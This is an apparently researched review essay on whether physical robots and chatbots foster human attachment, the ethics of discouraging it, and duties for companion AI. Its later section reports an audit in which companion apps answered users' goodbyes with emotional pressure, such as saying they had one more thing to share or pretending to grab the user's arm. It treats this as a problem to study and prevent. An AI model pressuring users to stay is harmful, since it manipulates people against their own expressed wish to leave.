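*Exploring the Effect of Robotic Embodiment and Empathetic Tone of LLMs* (Darwesh, Singh and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 60 people to talk briefly with GPT-4o through either the humanoid robot Pepper or a laptop, both of which spoke aloud. They discussed a fictional young woman in difficulty, then said how many hours they would volunteer to help her. The robot group offered an average of 3.7 hours and the laptop group 3.8. The groups did not differ significantly in how likeable or trustworthy they found the machine, or in their ratings of its social presence. The study could easily have missed a real difference of an hour, and a single conversation can't show whether a bond would form.

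A physical set-up can even make a machine seem less sociable. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) compared a physical repair task with an earlier online version that used the same AI architecture. The physical version scored lower on social presence (4.09 against 5.55) and on a combined rating of trust and competence (4.87 against 5.74). But people in the physical version had to handle wires and remember spoken instructions, which may have left them less attention for the machine's social behaviour. The two versions were also tested in separate studies, so the participants may have differed.

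Adding a virtual human body on a screen did not increase trust in *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025). People rated their trust in a voice-only helper at 7.5 out of 10 on average, and in a helper with a body at 7.05. They also rated the voice-only helper slightly higher for quality and effectiveness. These differences are small compared with how much individual ratings varied, but they give no sign that a visible body creates trust by itself.

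None of these studies measured attachment, let alone over weeks. Kian and colleagues came closest by having students use the machines at home for two weeks, but they did not ask whether anyone missed the robot afterwards.

### How could a body strengthen a bond?

Touch has the clearest biological basis. Khan and Blagrove report that skin-to-skin contact steadies a newborn's heart rate and temperature, and that holding a partner's hand reduces the brain's response to a threat, while holding a stranger's does not. Current robots lack the hardware to regulate a person's heart rate or temperature. Touching a robot may still be soothing, though the cortisol study by Imamura and colleagues suggests the effect doesn't depend on a history with the robot.

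Sharing a space also makes it easier for a robot and its owner to attend to the same thing. If the robot turns towards a photograph on the shelf, its owner can follow its gaze and start talking about the person pictured. Khan and Blagrove argue that a physical robot supports this kind of shared attention in ways that a flat screen can't, even if nobody touches the robot. A chatbot with a camera could comment on the same photograph only if its user pointed the phone at it.

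Lifelike movement can encourage people to treat a machine as a creature, as the Roomba's owners did. In the large PARO trial, residents could stroke the seal whether it was switched on or off. Its movement and sound held their attention but did not clearly improve their mood. Characters on a screen can also move, so the effects of movement may not depend on a physical body.

Robots can start contact, for instance by greeting someone who walks into the kitchen, but chatbots can also send the first message. *Deco* (2026) cites research on a chatbot called ComPeer as evidence that software feels more like a genuine social partner when it reaches out to its users. A robot's greeting may be harder to ignore than a phone notification, but these studies don't show whether that makes people fonder of the robot or more annoyed by it.

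A robot also has a fixed place in the home. Its owner sees it every morning, and visitors ask about it. An app is easier to forget, but it can go wherever its user goes. One person interviewed for *Digital Companionship* (2025) often walked in the park with "Emily", a companion on the chatbot app Replika. A tabletop robot would have stayed at home. So a body could strengthen attachment by making the companion part of the household, or weaken it by leaving the companion out of the rest of the user's life.

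People also have to build a relationship with a new robot from scratch, whereas an object they already cherish is familiar and has memories attached, as *Deco* points out. The project therefore extends such objects into AI companions. If people bonded with these companions quickly, the object's past could be the reason, and an identical new object with the same software might not have the same effect.

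### Virtual bodies in the room

Mixed-reality glasses could make a virtual character appear to sit on the user's sofa, which would give it presence without touch. Chen, Zhan and Jin (2026), in *If I Can See You*, asked 17 people with close AI companions to imagine this. Twelve described their companion as a close friend and five as a romantic partner. For three weeks, the participants kept a photo diary of moments when they used or wanted their companion. The researchers then used AI to produce pictures of the companion in those scenes and interviewed the participants about the pictures.

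Participants expected a visible companion to be more supportive but also more intrusive. The study calls this change "relational escalation", meaning that a body makes the relationship more present in everyday life and more consequential. A body could increase emotional dependence and lead people to share more sensitive information. Other people could also notice a relationship that had been private.

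A visible body might put some users off. Chen and colleagues found a tension between making the companion concrete and leaving room for imagination. Someone who has talked to a companion for a year may already have a face in mind, and a body that doesn't match could make the companion feel like a stranger.

No participant had lived with such a companion, and people often predict their own feelings badly. Participants came from online forums for AI companions, so they were probably more enthusiastic than most users. The study gives good reasons to test virtual bodies, but it can't show that they increase dependence. If a working version did increase attachment, touch could not explain it, because the user's hand would pass through the character.

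### Strong ties without a body

People can become deeply attached to software that has no body. Khan and Blagrove cite studies in which users called software companions friends, confided in them more over several months and grieved their loss. After a company changed their companion's personality, some users felt that a specific individual was gone.

One of these studies, by De Freitas and colleagues, examined users' reactions when companies discontinued companion apps or altered their characters. Khan and Blagrove classified it as evidence of an "affectional tie", as they did studies of Roomba owners, bomb-disposal operators and families who kept the reading robot Luka. This classification shows that a tie of this kind doesn't require a body, but it doesn't measure strength, so the ties may not have been equally strong.

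Some chatbot users still miss touch. The person who walked with Emily said it wasn't the same as holding hands with a human being, but a robot's hand might not have been much better.

These studies looked at people who were already using companion software, often heavily, so they don't show how many users become attached. Nobody gave the same people a robot to see whether their feelings changed. People's attachment to the software shows that a physical body isn't necessary, but a body could still make attachment stronger or more common.

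### Is touch the only difference?

Khan and Blagrove predict that a chatbot, a virtual character and a robot that offers no touch will have the same pattern of effects on a user's body. They expect a robot that responds to touch to differ from the other three only in effects that depend on contact.

Their list of possible effects covers body temperature, sleep, relief from stress and pain, distress at separation, and unwillingness to share the partner or accept a substitute. It also includes synchrony, in which the user's movements, speech or heartbeat align in time with the partner's. Temperature depends most clearly on contact. Pain relief is a borderline case because, according to the list, presence may provide some of it and touch may add more.

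In the same discussion, Khan and Blagrove call a physical body an "amplifier" of stress relief and synchrony, even without touch. That fits the prediction only if a profile includes which effects occur but not how large they are. The prediction is then hard to refute, because a robot that relieved twice as much stress as a chatbot would still have the same profile. A stricter version, in which effects that don't need touch are also the same size for robots and chatbots, would be easier to test and more useful to designers.

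Researchers could test the strict version by giving the same language model, voice and memory system to four companions:

- a plain speaker
- a character on a screen
- a robot that does not invite or respond to touch
- a warm, soft robot that responds to stroking

Researchers would randomly assign people to live with one of the four for several months. They could then measure cortisol and heart-rate variability during a stress test, film conversations to look for synchrony, and track sleep with a wristband. If the service failed for a day, they could ask people how they felt during the outage and after it ended.

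The strict prediction would fail if the robot without touch relieved stress clearly better than the speaker or the screen, or if the soft robot produced more synchrony in ordinary conversation, when nobody was touching it. The plain robot would need a shape that nobody wants to stroke, because disappointment could otherwise make it look less effective than it is.

Finding no significant difference would not confirm the prediction, because a small study can miss a large effect. The researchers would have to decide in advance what size of difference is too small to matter. They would need about 64 people with each of two companions to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. With groups as small as those in the study by Kian and colleagues, they could reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation.

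Khan and Blagrove's prediction also leaves part of attachment untested, because a robot might calm people no better than a chatbot and still be harder to replace. The researchers could check this with the substitution probe at the end of the trial. If many people with a robot insisted on keeping the old machine when offered a new one with all its memories, the body would matter to their attachment even if it had no measurable effect on their stress.

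## Should robots be designed to discourage attachment?

Philosophers and roboticists have argued for more than twenty years about whether people should bond with robots. Their arguments give good reasons to stop companies from exploiting such bonds and to protect people who can't tell that a robot is a machine, but much weaker reasons to make robots less lovable for everyone.

A manufacturer could obey a rule against exploitation without discouraging attachment. Its robotic cat could purr as warmly as the owner liked, as long as nobody used her fondness for it to sell her things or keep her paying. A rule against attachment would also require the manufacturer to tone down the purring.

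An invented case shows where the positions differ. Nora is 82, widowed, and has mild dementia. Her daughter bought her a cheap robotic cat that purrs, meows and rolls over but can't talk, and Nora calls it Smoky. She says she sleeps better with it on the bed. Most of the time she knows it runs on batteries, but some evenings she puts out milk for it. Lately she has turned down two lunch invitations because she didn't want to leave it alone.

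### Arguments for discouraging attachment

One worry is that the attachment is one-sided. Scheutz, in *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots*, points out that human emotions evolved among creatures that shared them. Empathy or guilt may stop someone from cheating a friend, but a robot has no such feelings. Scheutz, writing when home robots meant the Roomba and the AIBO, gave the example of a hacker who takes over a robot and uses its owner's trust to talk her into buying things. Nora's cat can't recommend anything, but a talking successor with a language model could, and a manufacturer that sold advertising could have it do so without a hacker.

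Better security and a ban on selling through the robot would solve the problem in this example without making Nora less fond of the cat. Scheutz could answer that safeguards fail, and that a weaker bond would limit the damage when they do. But con artists exploit affection between people too, and nobody concludes that people should have fewer friends. Scheutz's own proposed remedy was to give robots emotional mechanisms that might one day let them have feelings about themselves and others, not to make robots colder.

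In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people will inevitably own the robots they make, so they must not make any to which they would owe something. In *Clones should not be slaves* (2015), she gives up the slogan because the word "slave" always brings its human history with it, but she keeps the argument. She would have manufacturers back up a robot's memory continuously and mass-produce its body, so that nobody would hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building. She also thinks that robots should not look human if that can be avoided, and that owners should be able to inspect the program behind the friendly manner.

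Her other premise is that human time and attention are scarce. She would judge over-identifying with a machine by how much time and money a person gives it, what they give up to do so, and whether the benefits outweigh the loss to them and to anyone they neglect. Nora's two missed lunches are a loss of this kind, and they come from a mistaken sense of duty, since the cat doesn't mind being left.

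Bryson doesn't want to stop people naming or petting their robots, and she concedes that some isolated people may be better off for becoming emotionally engaged with one. *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (Bryson, 2016) compares robots to fictional characters and plush toys, which people can care about while knowing that they feel nothing. She wants "most healthy adult citizens" to have the information to make that judgement. Nora can make it on most days, but not on some evenings.

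In *Robots are not just tools*, Prescott (2017) rejects the view that robots are just tools, which Bryson's argument relies on. Carpenter's interviews with bomb-disposal technicians showed that people don't always treat robots as tools. Bryson can reply that feeling an obligation doesn't create one. Her worry about scarce attention is harder to defend in general, because it assumes that time with a robot replaces time with people. The BOCCO emo trial, for example, found no clear drop in contact with friends and family.

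The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the most direct attack on robotic pets. Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, reasons as follows:

1. Most of the important benefits of a robotic pet depend on the owner taking it, consciously or unconsciously, for a real animal.
2. To benefit much, owners must therefore systematically delude themselves.
3. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately, and this kind of sentimentality violates it.
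4. Manufacturers act wrongly when their designs presuppose or encourage the delusion.

Sparrow had in mind Sony's advertising, which called AIBO "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". He also made the political objection that older people are lonely largely because of social changes, such as children moving away for work, and that offering them robots treats this as a problem for each family to solve by buying something.

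The first step is a psychological claim that looks too strong. Some people with dementia have enjoyed robotic pets while knowing the pets weren't real. Sparrow allows for this by including unconscious mistakes, but that makes the claim very hard to test, because an owner who says she knows her pet is a machine may still be unconsciously mistaken.

Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, disputes the charge of sentimentality by drawing on an old puzzle in the philosophy of art about why people feel real emotions for characters they know are invented. A reader who cries over Anna Karenina isn't deluded, so perhaps the owner of a robotic dog needn't be either. The philosopher Russell Blackford accepts that there may be some self-indulgence in such feelings but thinks it's mild enough to tolerate. Sparrow could answer that a novel ends, whereas a robotic pet is there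 every morning and may gradually change what its owner believes.

Sparrow still puts self-deception at the centre of his view. In *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots*, he holds that cruelty to a robot can reveal a real vice but that kindness to one deserves no praise. He makes an exception for someone who honestly mistakes the robot for a creature that can benefit. Nora may be such a person on the evenings when she gives the cat milk. Her illness causes the mistake, so it would be odd to say that she is neglecting a duty to see the world accurately. If anyone has done wrong, it is the people who made the cat or gave it to her.

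A different argument about deception focuses on vulnerable people like Nora. Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robots, Ethics, and Intimacy*, point to work by Sharkey and Sharkey on what can happen when children or older people come to trust a robot that looks after them. In this argument, deception doesn't have to be intended. Some butterflies have the markings of an inedible species, and birds avoid them although no one set out to fool the birds. Similarly, if Nora believes that Smoky loves her, the cat has deceived her whatever its designers intended.

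Deception of this kind becomes wrong when it does harm. Nora might neglect her friends, or her daughter might visit less because Nora seems to have company. If the robot talks, Nora might also follow advice that doesn't suit her situation. The proposed remedy is to treat robots for young children and vulnerable older people somewhat like medicines, keeping them off the market until the manufacturer has shown that they help.

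Some philosophers reply that deception requires an intention to create a false belief, and that PARO's makers never meant anyone to take it for a living seal. This is mostly a dispute about the word "deception", because Nora would put out the milk either way. A bigger difficulty is that the harms are largely predictions. If they don't happen and the false belief comforts her, this argument gives no grounds for objecting, though Sparrow would still object.

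### Arguments for allowing or encouraging it

The simplest reason to allow attachment is that it might help. The trials of robotic pets found modest benefits that often faded, and they haven't shown that attachment caused them. Some people who work in dementia care still see attachment as part of the treatment. *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* (Koh, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues, 2023) compares robotic pets with doll therapy, in which people with dementia look after a doll that some take for a real baby. Supporters of doll therapy say that attachment to the doll can meet a need for safety or relieve stress, and that carers should respect the person's choice wherever they can.

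Respect for choice matters even if the benefit is small. Borenstein and Arkin note that a companion robot adds to the relationships people can choose from, and that someone who is shy or disabled, or who has had bad experiences, might prefer one. But they also note that the choice may rest on the false belief that the robot cares, and that life with a partner who never leaves may affect how a person develops socially. They don't decide whether companies should build intimate robots, but they argue that anyone who does is obliged to prevent the harm the robots could cause.

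Mild dementia doesn't take away Nora's right to keep a real or robotic cat. On a good day, her daughter could ask what Nora would want to happen if she came to believe that Smoky was alive. Nora's answer should probably count for more than anything she says while she believes this, although some people would give more weight to whatever comforts her at the time.

Others want a robot because they have loved a real animal. UnHerd's *Robo dogs are man's best fiend* (2026) quotes someone who found it too heartbreaking to lose a dog and thinks "A robot dog like this is perfect." The article itself is hostile to robot dogs, complaining that they make no demands and give their owners only what suits them. A robot may also fail to spare its owner the heartbreak, since most dogs live far longer than the 18 months before Jibo's farewell.

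The philosopher John Danaher goes further and defends friendship with robots. Aristotle distinguished friends who are useful or pleasant from friends who wish each other well for their own sake. Most people would accept that a robot can be useful and pleasant, but Danaher argues that it could in principle also be the deeper kind of friend. Nobody can look inside a human friend's mind, he says, so we judge friends by how they consistently behave, and we should judge robots the same way.

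The obvious objection is that a person's kind behaviour is good evidence of kind feelings, whereas engineers can produce the behaviour without the feelings. Danaher answers that consistent behaviour is enough, but that will not persuade anyone who wants to be loved as well as treated lovingly. The objection matters less in Smoky's case, because Smoky purrs for anybody. Danaher's more modest claim, that robot friends can add to human ones, fits Nora better, but only if she starts going to lunch again.

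Darling, who writes about robot ethics, suggests that people think of robots as they do domestic animals, as partners. The comparison makes a bond with a robot seem fairly ordinary, since most people who love their dogs still love their families. Critics object that a dog can suffer and be fond of its owner, and a robot can't. That difference matters a great deal to what people owe a robot, but much less to whether the bond is bad for people. A more worrying difference is that a company can change a robot's behavior overnight or charge a monthly fee for its companionship, which no company can do with a dog. Darling's comparison is therefore a good argument for letting people bond with robots, but it gives them little reason to trust the companies that sell them.

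Even companies that build robots for bonding are wary of calling attachment the goal. Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company behind the furry robot Familiar, told Banino that the test of success is whether owners become more connected to their lives, "not more attached to the machine". The robot has no screen or notifications, and is meant to nudge people who have been staring at their phones for too long. Renfrew also said the company's business model does not profit from the time people spend with the robot.

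But a company can profit from owners' attachment even if it doesn't profit from the time they spend with the robot. Familiar's price should "resemble" the cost of owning a pet, which might mean continuing payments. If so, the company would gain from owners who hardly play with the robot but can't bear to give it up. Renfrew's test is still a good one, and the company could apply it by recording how often owners see other people before and after they get a Familiar, which isn't due on sale until 2027.

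### Positions in between

Scheutz later co-wrote a more moderate proposal with Law and colleagues (2022). They accept that attachment may make a robot easier to interact with and more effective, as well as providing company. They list risks ranging from using the robot less well to being influenced by it without noticing. Their guidelines aim to keep as much of the benefit as possible by changing how people think of their relationships with robots.

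For Nora, that might mean treating Smoky as something to share with visitors. One care worker in the study by Koh and colleagues described a resident with very little speech who answered questions about her robotic cat but often not about anything else. But people may not accept the relationship the designers have in mind, and Nora may not remember it.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo would judge a robot's design by whether it evokes feelings that fit the robot's real capacities and moral status. A design can fail by evoking too much feeling, too little, or the wrong kind. A robotic cat feels nothing, so its owner may enjoy stroking it but shouldn't be made to feel cruel for going out. The principle would allow the cat to purr, but not to meow plaintively whenever its owner put on a coat. If engineers ever built a robotic cat that could suffer, the same principle would require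 its design to make that suffering plain, and a cold, machine-like shell would be a fault.

Schwitzgebel and Sebo recognise that the principle will become harder to apply as robots grow more sophisticated, because people will disagree about which robots can feel. They also recognise that it may conflict with freedom of choice, since some owners want a robot that evokes stronger feelings than a machine deserves. Bryson would avoid the first problem by never building a robot that might suffer, but this assumes engineers can tell which robots might.

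The ethics committee of the CNRS, France's national research organisation, calls for vigilance and better evidence in *The phenomenon of attachment to 'social' robots* (2024), which covers chatbots as well as physical robots. The committee expects attachment to have some benefits, such as encouraging patients to take their medication, but warns of dependence, manipulation, loss of privacy and withdrawal from other people. It acknowledges that firm conclusions are still difficult to draw. It endorses earlier advice that manufacturers should limit how far they personify robots and tell users that they are talking to a machine.

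Its own five recommendations are for researchers:

- train scientists and engineers in the ethics of such robots
- question the purpose of each project, including whether the robot needs a human form or simulated emotions
- run large, long-term studies in realistic settings, both of users and of how robots affect relationships between people
- make this research independent, and involve fields such as psychology and law
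- set up an observatory to collect data on how people use the robots and what happens to them

The committee singled out researchers because they help create users' attachment to robots. Publicly funded laboratories study what makes people engage with a robot, and companies can use the results in their products. The committee says few of these researchers have fully grasped the ethical questions.

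Parts of the opinion show why better studies are needed. Citing a newspaper interview, it reports that some US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan risked their lives rather than lose a robot. But the technicians in Carpenter's research denied that concern for a robot affected their decisions. Long-term studies could replace such stories with evidence, but they won't help a manufacturer that has to decide this year whether its robot cat should meow at the door. Nora's daughter could still do a small version herself by noting for a few months how Nora sleeps and how often she goes out.

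HRI Value Compass' *Autonomy*, part of a guide to values in robot design that draws on focus groups and published research, takes a stricter view. It treats attachment as a threat to the user's independence of mind and concludes that excessive attachment is always undesirable because the robot is artificial. Since "excessive" already means too much, this conclusion is of limited use without a threshold, and the guide doesn't give one. It does usefully point out that attachment is hard to minimise even when users know exactly what the robot is.

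### What do care staff and the public say?

People who look after residents with dementia seem to worry less about deception than philosophers do. Koh and colleagues analysed interviews from 2021 with 12 care professionals and 10 managers in eight Irish nursing homes. All watched a five-minute video about PARO and the Joy for All robotic cat, and seven had used a robotic pet with residents. Most went along with residents who thought the pet was alive, and some believed this helped. They liked the pets to look realistic for the same reason.

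They described attachment mainly as something to manage. One home looked for more robotic pets after a resident refused to share hers. Some staff had gradually withdrawn a robot when a resident's attachment to it disrupted her daily routine. Another resident, who couldn't walk safely on her own, kept getting up to fetch milk for her robotic pet and became irritated when staff stopped her. Nora's saucer of milk could become dangerous in the same way. One care professional thought staff should introduce the pet as a robot, because a resident who never saw it eat or drink might become distressed.

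These interviews are limited evidence about ethics. The original study asked what helps or hinders nursing homes in using robotic pets, so participants may have had moral doubts that nobody asked about. Staff also benefit when a robot keeps a resident calm, which gives them a reason to view it favorably. The researchers didn't interview any residents.

A small British survey found similar views among the public. *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people* (Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues, 2020) reports on 67 visitors to a science gallery who handled PARO, the robotic dinosaur Pleo, and a Joy for All cat and dog. Their average age was 28, and 11 had a relative with dementia. When asked an open question about ethical concerns, 40 people said they had none, seven mentioned reduced human contact and four mentioned deception. Thirty-nine said they would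 buy one of the devices for an older relative.

Visitors then rated a list of possible problems from 1 (not at all a concern) to 7 (very much a concern):

| Possible problem | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Some people can't afford a robot | 4.72 |
| Carers use robots for their own convenience | 3.98 |
| Robots treat older people like children | 3.45 |
| Robots deceive people | 3.44 |
| People have less human contact | 3.06 |
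| Robots cause injury | 2.38 |
| Robots invade privacy | 2.17 |

Only four participants mentioned deception unprompted, but when it was listed as a concern, participants rated it not far below the middle of the scale. The concern may therefore be unfamiliar to them rather than unimportant. Participants were also young, and had chosen to visit an exhibition about technology and human connection and then to play with robots. Bradwell and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that ethicists' concerns are unlikely to stop people from using companion robots, but this doesn't show that the concerns are mistaken.

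Neither study addressed whether manufacturers should discourage attachment, and both concerned robotic pets that can't hold a conversation. People who are unconcerned by a robotic cat that purrs might feel differently about one that tells their mother it loves her.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Better studies could settle the disputes about how robots affect people, but the others would remain even if everyone agreed on the results. The table sorts the main disputes of both kinds as they apply to Nora.

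| Question | Fact or value? | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does Smoky comfort her only when she thinks it's alive? | Fact | Comparing her mood on days when she knows it's a machine and days when she doesn't |
| Does the cat keep her away from people? | Fact | Counting visits and outings before and after it arrived |
| Would a less lovable cat help her just as much? | Fact | A trial that randomly gives people one version or the other |
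| Is a false belief bad for her if it comforts her and does no harm? | Value | Argument about what makes a life go well |
| Should her wishes on a good day override what soothes her on a bad one? | Value | Argument about how dementia affects a person's right to decide |
| Must manufacturers prove that a robot helps, or must critics prove that it harms? | Mostly value | Argument about who should bear the risk, informed by how large it is |

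Sparrow and the care staff expect different things from a robotic pet, and they would still disagree if a perfect trial showed that residents were happier because they believed in it. The argument from vulnerability is more open to evidence. Someone who objects to Smoky only because of the harm it may do should change their mind if Nora thrives.

Hardly anyone on either side defends exploitation. Scheutz fears it, Borenstein and Arkin's duty to prevent harm would cover it, and Renfrew says his company has no financial reason to engage in it. A rule against it could therefore win support from people who disagree about nearly everything else, though they could still argue about its scope. If a talking Smoky begged Nora not to go out because the manufacturer earned more when she stayed in, that would plainly be exploitation. Nora would miss just as many lunches if the designers had added the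 same plea only because real cats seem to complain, but it would be harder to call that exploitation.

A rule against exploitation would therefore not protect her completely. Protecting her would also take a second rule, against behaviour that makes a user feel responsible for a machine's feelings. Bryson has reason to support this second rule, and so do Schwitzgebel and Sebo. Neither rule requires making the cat less lovable. Only Sparrow's argument clearly implies that it should be, and that argument depends on a doubtful psychological claim and a duty he calls weak.

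For Nora, there are simpler things to try before a redesign. Her daughter could switch the cat off before lunch and say it's asleep, although that would add another deception. Or her friends could invite her to bring Smoky.

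## Which duties proposed for chatbot companions apply to robots, and what does a body add?

Most of the duties proposed for companion chatbots also apply to talking robots, because they concern what a machine says to its user. A body makes it harder to meet the duties to tell people they are dealing with a machine and to let them leave. It also raises questions that chatbot designers hardly face, such as when a robot may touch someone and whether a repair shop may send back a different robot.

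### What the chatbot debate asks for

Researchers and AI companies largely agree on how a companion chatbot should behave. It should say that it is a machine, and it should not claim to have feelings or an exclusive bond with the user. It should let users leave without pleading with them to stay. It should also notice when someone is becoming dependent on it and point them towards other people.

Leading AI companies have put much of this into their published rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, had a section called "Respect real-world ties" that ruled out any relationship with the model that undermines a user's capacity or desire for human relationships. Neither users nor outside developers could switch the rule off. A model could tell a lonely user that it was there to talk, but not that it wished it could hold them. Users were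 still free to be fond of the model. If a user confessed romantic feelings, it could answer warmly and say the feelings were fine as long as they didn't make the user withdraw from other parts of life.

*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post by OpenAI staff, says ChatGPT should be warm without trying to form emotional bonds, and that giving it romantic interests or a fear of death would invite unhealthy dependence. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec, built around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions "philosophically and practically similar".

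*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model Claude. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* quotes a rule that Claude must never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. When people seek emotional support from Claude, Anthropic wants it to respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI.

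### How strong is the evidence?

The best evidence concerns companions that plead with users to stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six companion apps by having a language model play a user who chatted for four exchanges and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used emotional pressure, most often by suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellbeing companion called Flourish, never used emotional pressure, so a companion app can let users leave without it. The audit can't show that the companies planned these replies. Character.ai, for example, hosts characters that its users created.

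The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and randomly varied its reply to their goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. They stayed for 98 seconds when the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, and for 63 seconds when it pretended to grab them by the arm. They also wrote more messages after these replies. Anger helped explain the extra messages. Curiosity also kept people engaged, but enjoyment did not.

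In a further experiment, needy and coercive lines increased people's desire to quit the app the most, so companies have a commercial reason to drop them. They have less reason to drop teasing lines such as "one more thing". These results show that pleading can delay someone who barely knows the chatbot by a minute or so, but they don't show that it causes attachment. The delay is enough to justify the duty, because the tactic works against the wish to leave that the user has just expressed.

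Evidence about heavy use is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it for longer ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less. If the study's coefficients are per minute, as its graphs suggest, ten more minutes a day was associated with about one more point of dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and 0.3 more points of loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4. Few people used it that much, since the average was 5.3 minutes a day.

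The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or voice and to different topics, but participants chose how long to talk. Those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Its results give designers a reason to look out for heavy users, but not to cap everyone's time.

Robots mostly speak, and in the trial, people who used voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed for the same amount of time, though these advantages faded with heavier use. Dependence also rose more steeply with longer use when the researchers set impersonal topics, such as how history shaped technology, than when people chose their own. A robot that talks only about the weather and pill reminders may therefore be no safer than one that asks about its owner's life.

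In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (November 2026), Nguyen, Li and colleagues looked for warning signs in 114 conversations donated by 110 users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations and evidence of harm in 10.5%. The 63.2% figure isn't a rate of dependence, because the most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which they don't consider harmful in itself, and just five conversations contained 61% of the messages they flagged. Their list of harms also includes dependency and attachment, so overreliance and harm overlap partly by definition.

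The same study tested whether language models could spot 14 such behaviours. At least one set-up did well on 12 of them, but none could detect users who said they no longer needed to talk to other people, or who kept returning compulsively. These two behaviours were also the rarest, with six examples in total, so the study was a weak test of whether models can detect them. But they are the closest to emotional dependence as defined here, and a companion that relied on such a detector could miss the people who most need help.

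Nguyen and colleagues recommend gentle responses that fit the user's pattern of behavior. For example, if someone keeps asking a companion to judge their relationships, the companion might ask what the person thinks before offering a view. More intrusive steps would need stronger evidence, since interrupting a supportive relationship by mistake can also do harm.

### Could a phone do the same?

One test of what a body adds is whether the same companion running on a phone could cause the same problem. If it could, the chatbot duty probably needs no special version for robots.

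| Duty | Could a phone cause the same problem? | What happens to the duty in a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Say that it is a machine | Yes, but a phone doesn't move like an animal | Changed: movement can undercut the words, and a person may be at the controls |
| Don't plead when the user leaves | It can plead, but it can't follow anyone | Changed: the robot must also keep out of the way |
| Don't claim feelings | Yes, in speech or with an animated face | Unchanged, though whimpers and drooping heads count too |
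| Don't claim an exclusive bond | Yes | Unchanged |
| Notice growing dependence | Yes | Unchanged |
| Point to other people | Yes, and it can also ring them | Unchanged |
| Touch only when welcome | No, apart from vibrating | New |
| Approach only when welcome | It can ring, but its owner can leave it in a drawer | New |
| Consider other people in the home | Partly, though a phone usually has one user | Mostly new |
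| Take care over repair and replacement | Rarely, because the companion can reappear on the next phone | New |
| Keep the companion available | Yes | Unchanged in principle, but a robot's maker has more ways to comply |

A robot could detect signs of dependence, such as its owner no longer going out, but so could a phone, which can already track its owner's movements and calls. With either device, the company would have to watch the user closely. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become surveillance, especially if the company reused the results to increase engagement.

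### Saying that it is a machine

A robot dog is plainly not human, whereas someone typing to a stranger online may not know whether a person is answering. Owners are more likely to be wrong about whether the robot is alive or cares about them than about whether it is human.

A spoken reminder may do little to correct that mistake. Suppose Nora, the widow with mild dementia, had a talking version of her robotic cat. It might tell her at six o'clock that it was a machine, then spend the evening purring and nuzzling her hand. She could forget the reminder while the cat was still moving. An animated cat on a phone would cause a milder version of this problem. A body makes it worse, probably most of all for people with poor memory.

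Chatbot rules may also be written for older users than many robots have. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) sets out principles for users aged 13 to 17. Moxie, a talking robot, was for children aged five to ten. A five-year-old may not understand a disclosure that works for a teenager.

A robot that says only that it is a machine can also mislead its owner, if a person is controlling it or writing its replies. Human operators still control 1X's humanoid NEO, and human staff wrote the replies that the small robot BOCCO emo read out in its loneliness trial. Manufacturers should say when a person is watching or speaking through a robot. A company could hide staff behind a chatbot too, but a mobile robot could also let them move around the owner's bedroom.

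### Letting the user leave

In the audit by De Freitas and colleagues, about one in seven manipulative replies suggested restraining the user, physically or otherwise. A robot with hands could hold a user's arm, which a chatbot can only pretend to do. A small robot on wheels could follow its owner to the door or stop in the doorway, and an owner who is unsteady on her feet could fall.

A robot with a camera could also respond as soon as its owner reached for her coat, without waiting for a goodbye. In the three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues checked, only 12% to 23% of conversations included a goodbye, although goodbyes were more common in longer chats. The duty should therefore cover any sign that someone is leaving and any response that makes leaving harder. A rule that mentions only speech would miss a plaintive meow, which contains no claim about feelings.

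Care homes may need an exception. A robot could reasonably respond if a confused resident heads outside at night, but it could do so by alerting staff without blocking his path.

Nobody in the experiments had to walk past a robot, so we don't know how much longer that would make people stay, but a manufacturer shouldn't need to know this before programming its robot to move aside.

### Touch, approach and other people

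OpenAI treated "I wish I could be right there with you to hold you" as an escalation of emotional closeness. A chatbot can't act on that line, but a robot with arms could offer the hug, which raises the practical questions of who starts the contact and whether the user can end it. Someone who picks up a robotic seal has chosen to touch it and can put it down, but a robot that embraces a crying user starts the contact without her choosing it. Robots that help people out of chairs have to touch them, but they can ask first.

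The case for this duty rests mainly on consent, because there is little evidence that a robot's touch strengthens attachment. The duty would matter more if future robots could steady a user's heart rate or temperature through contact, which current robots can't.

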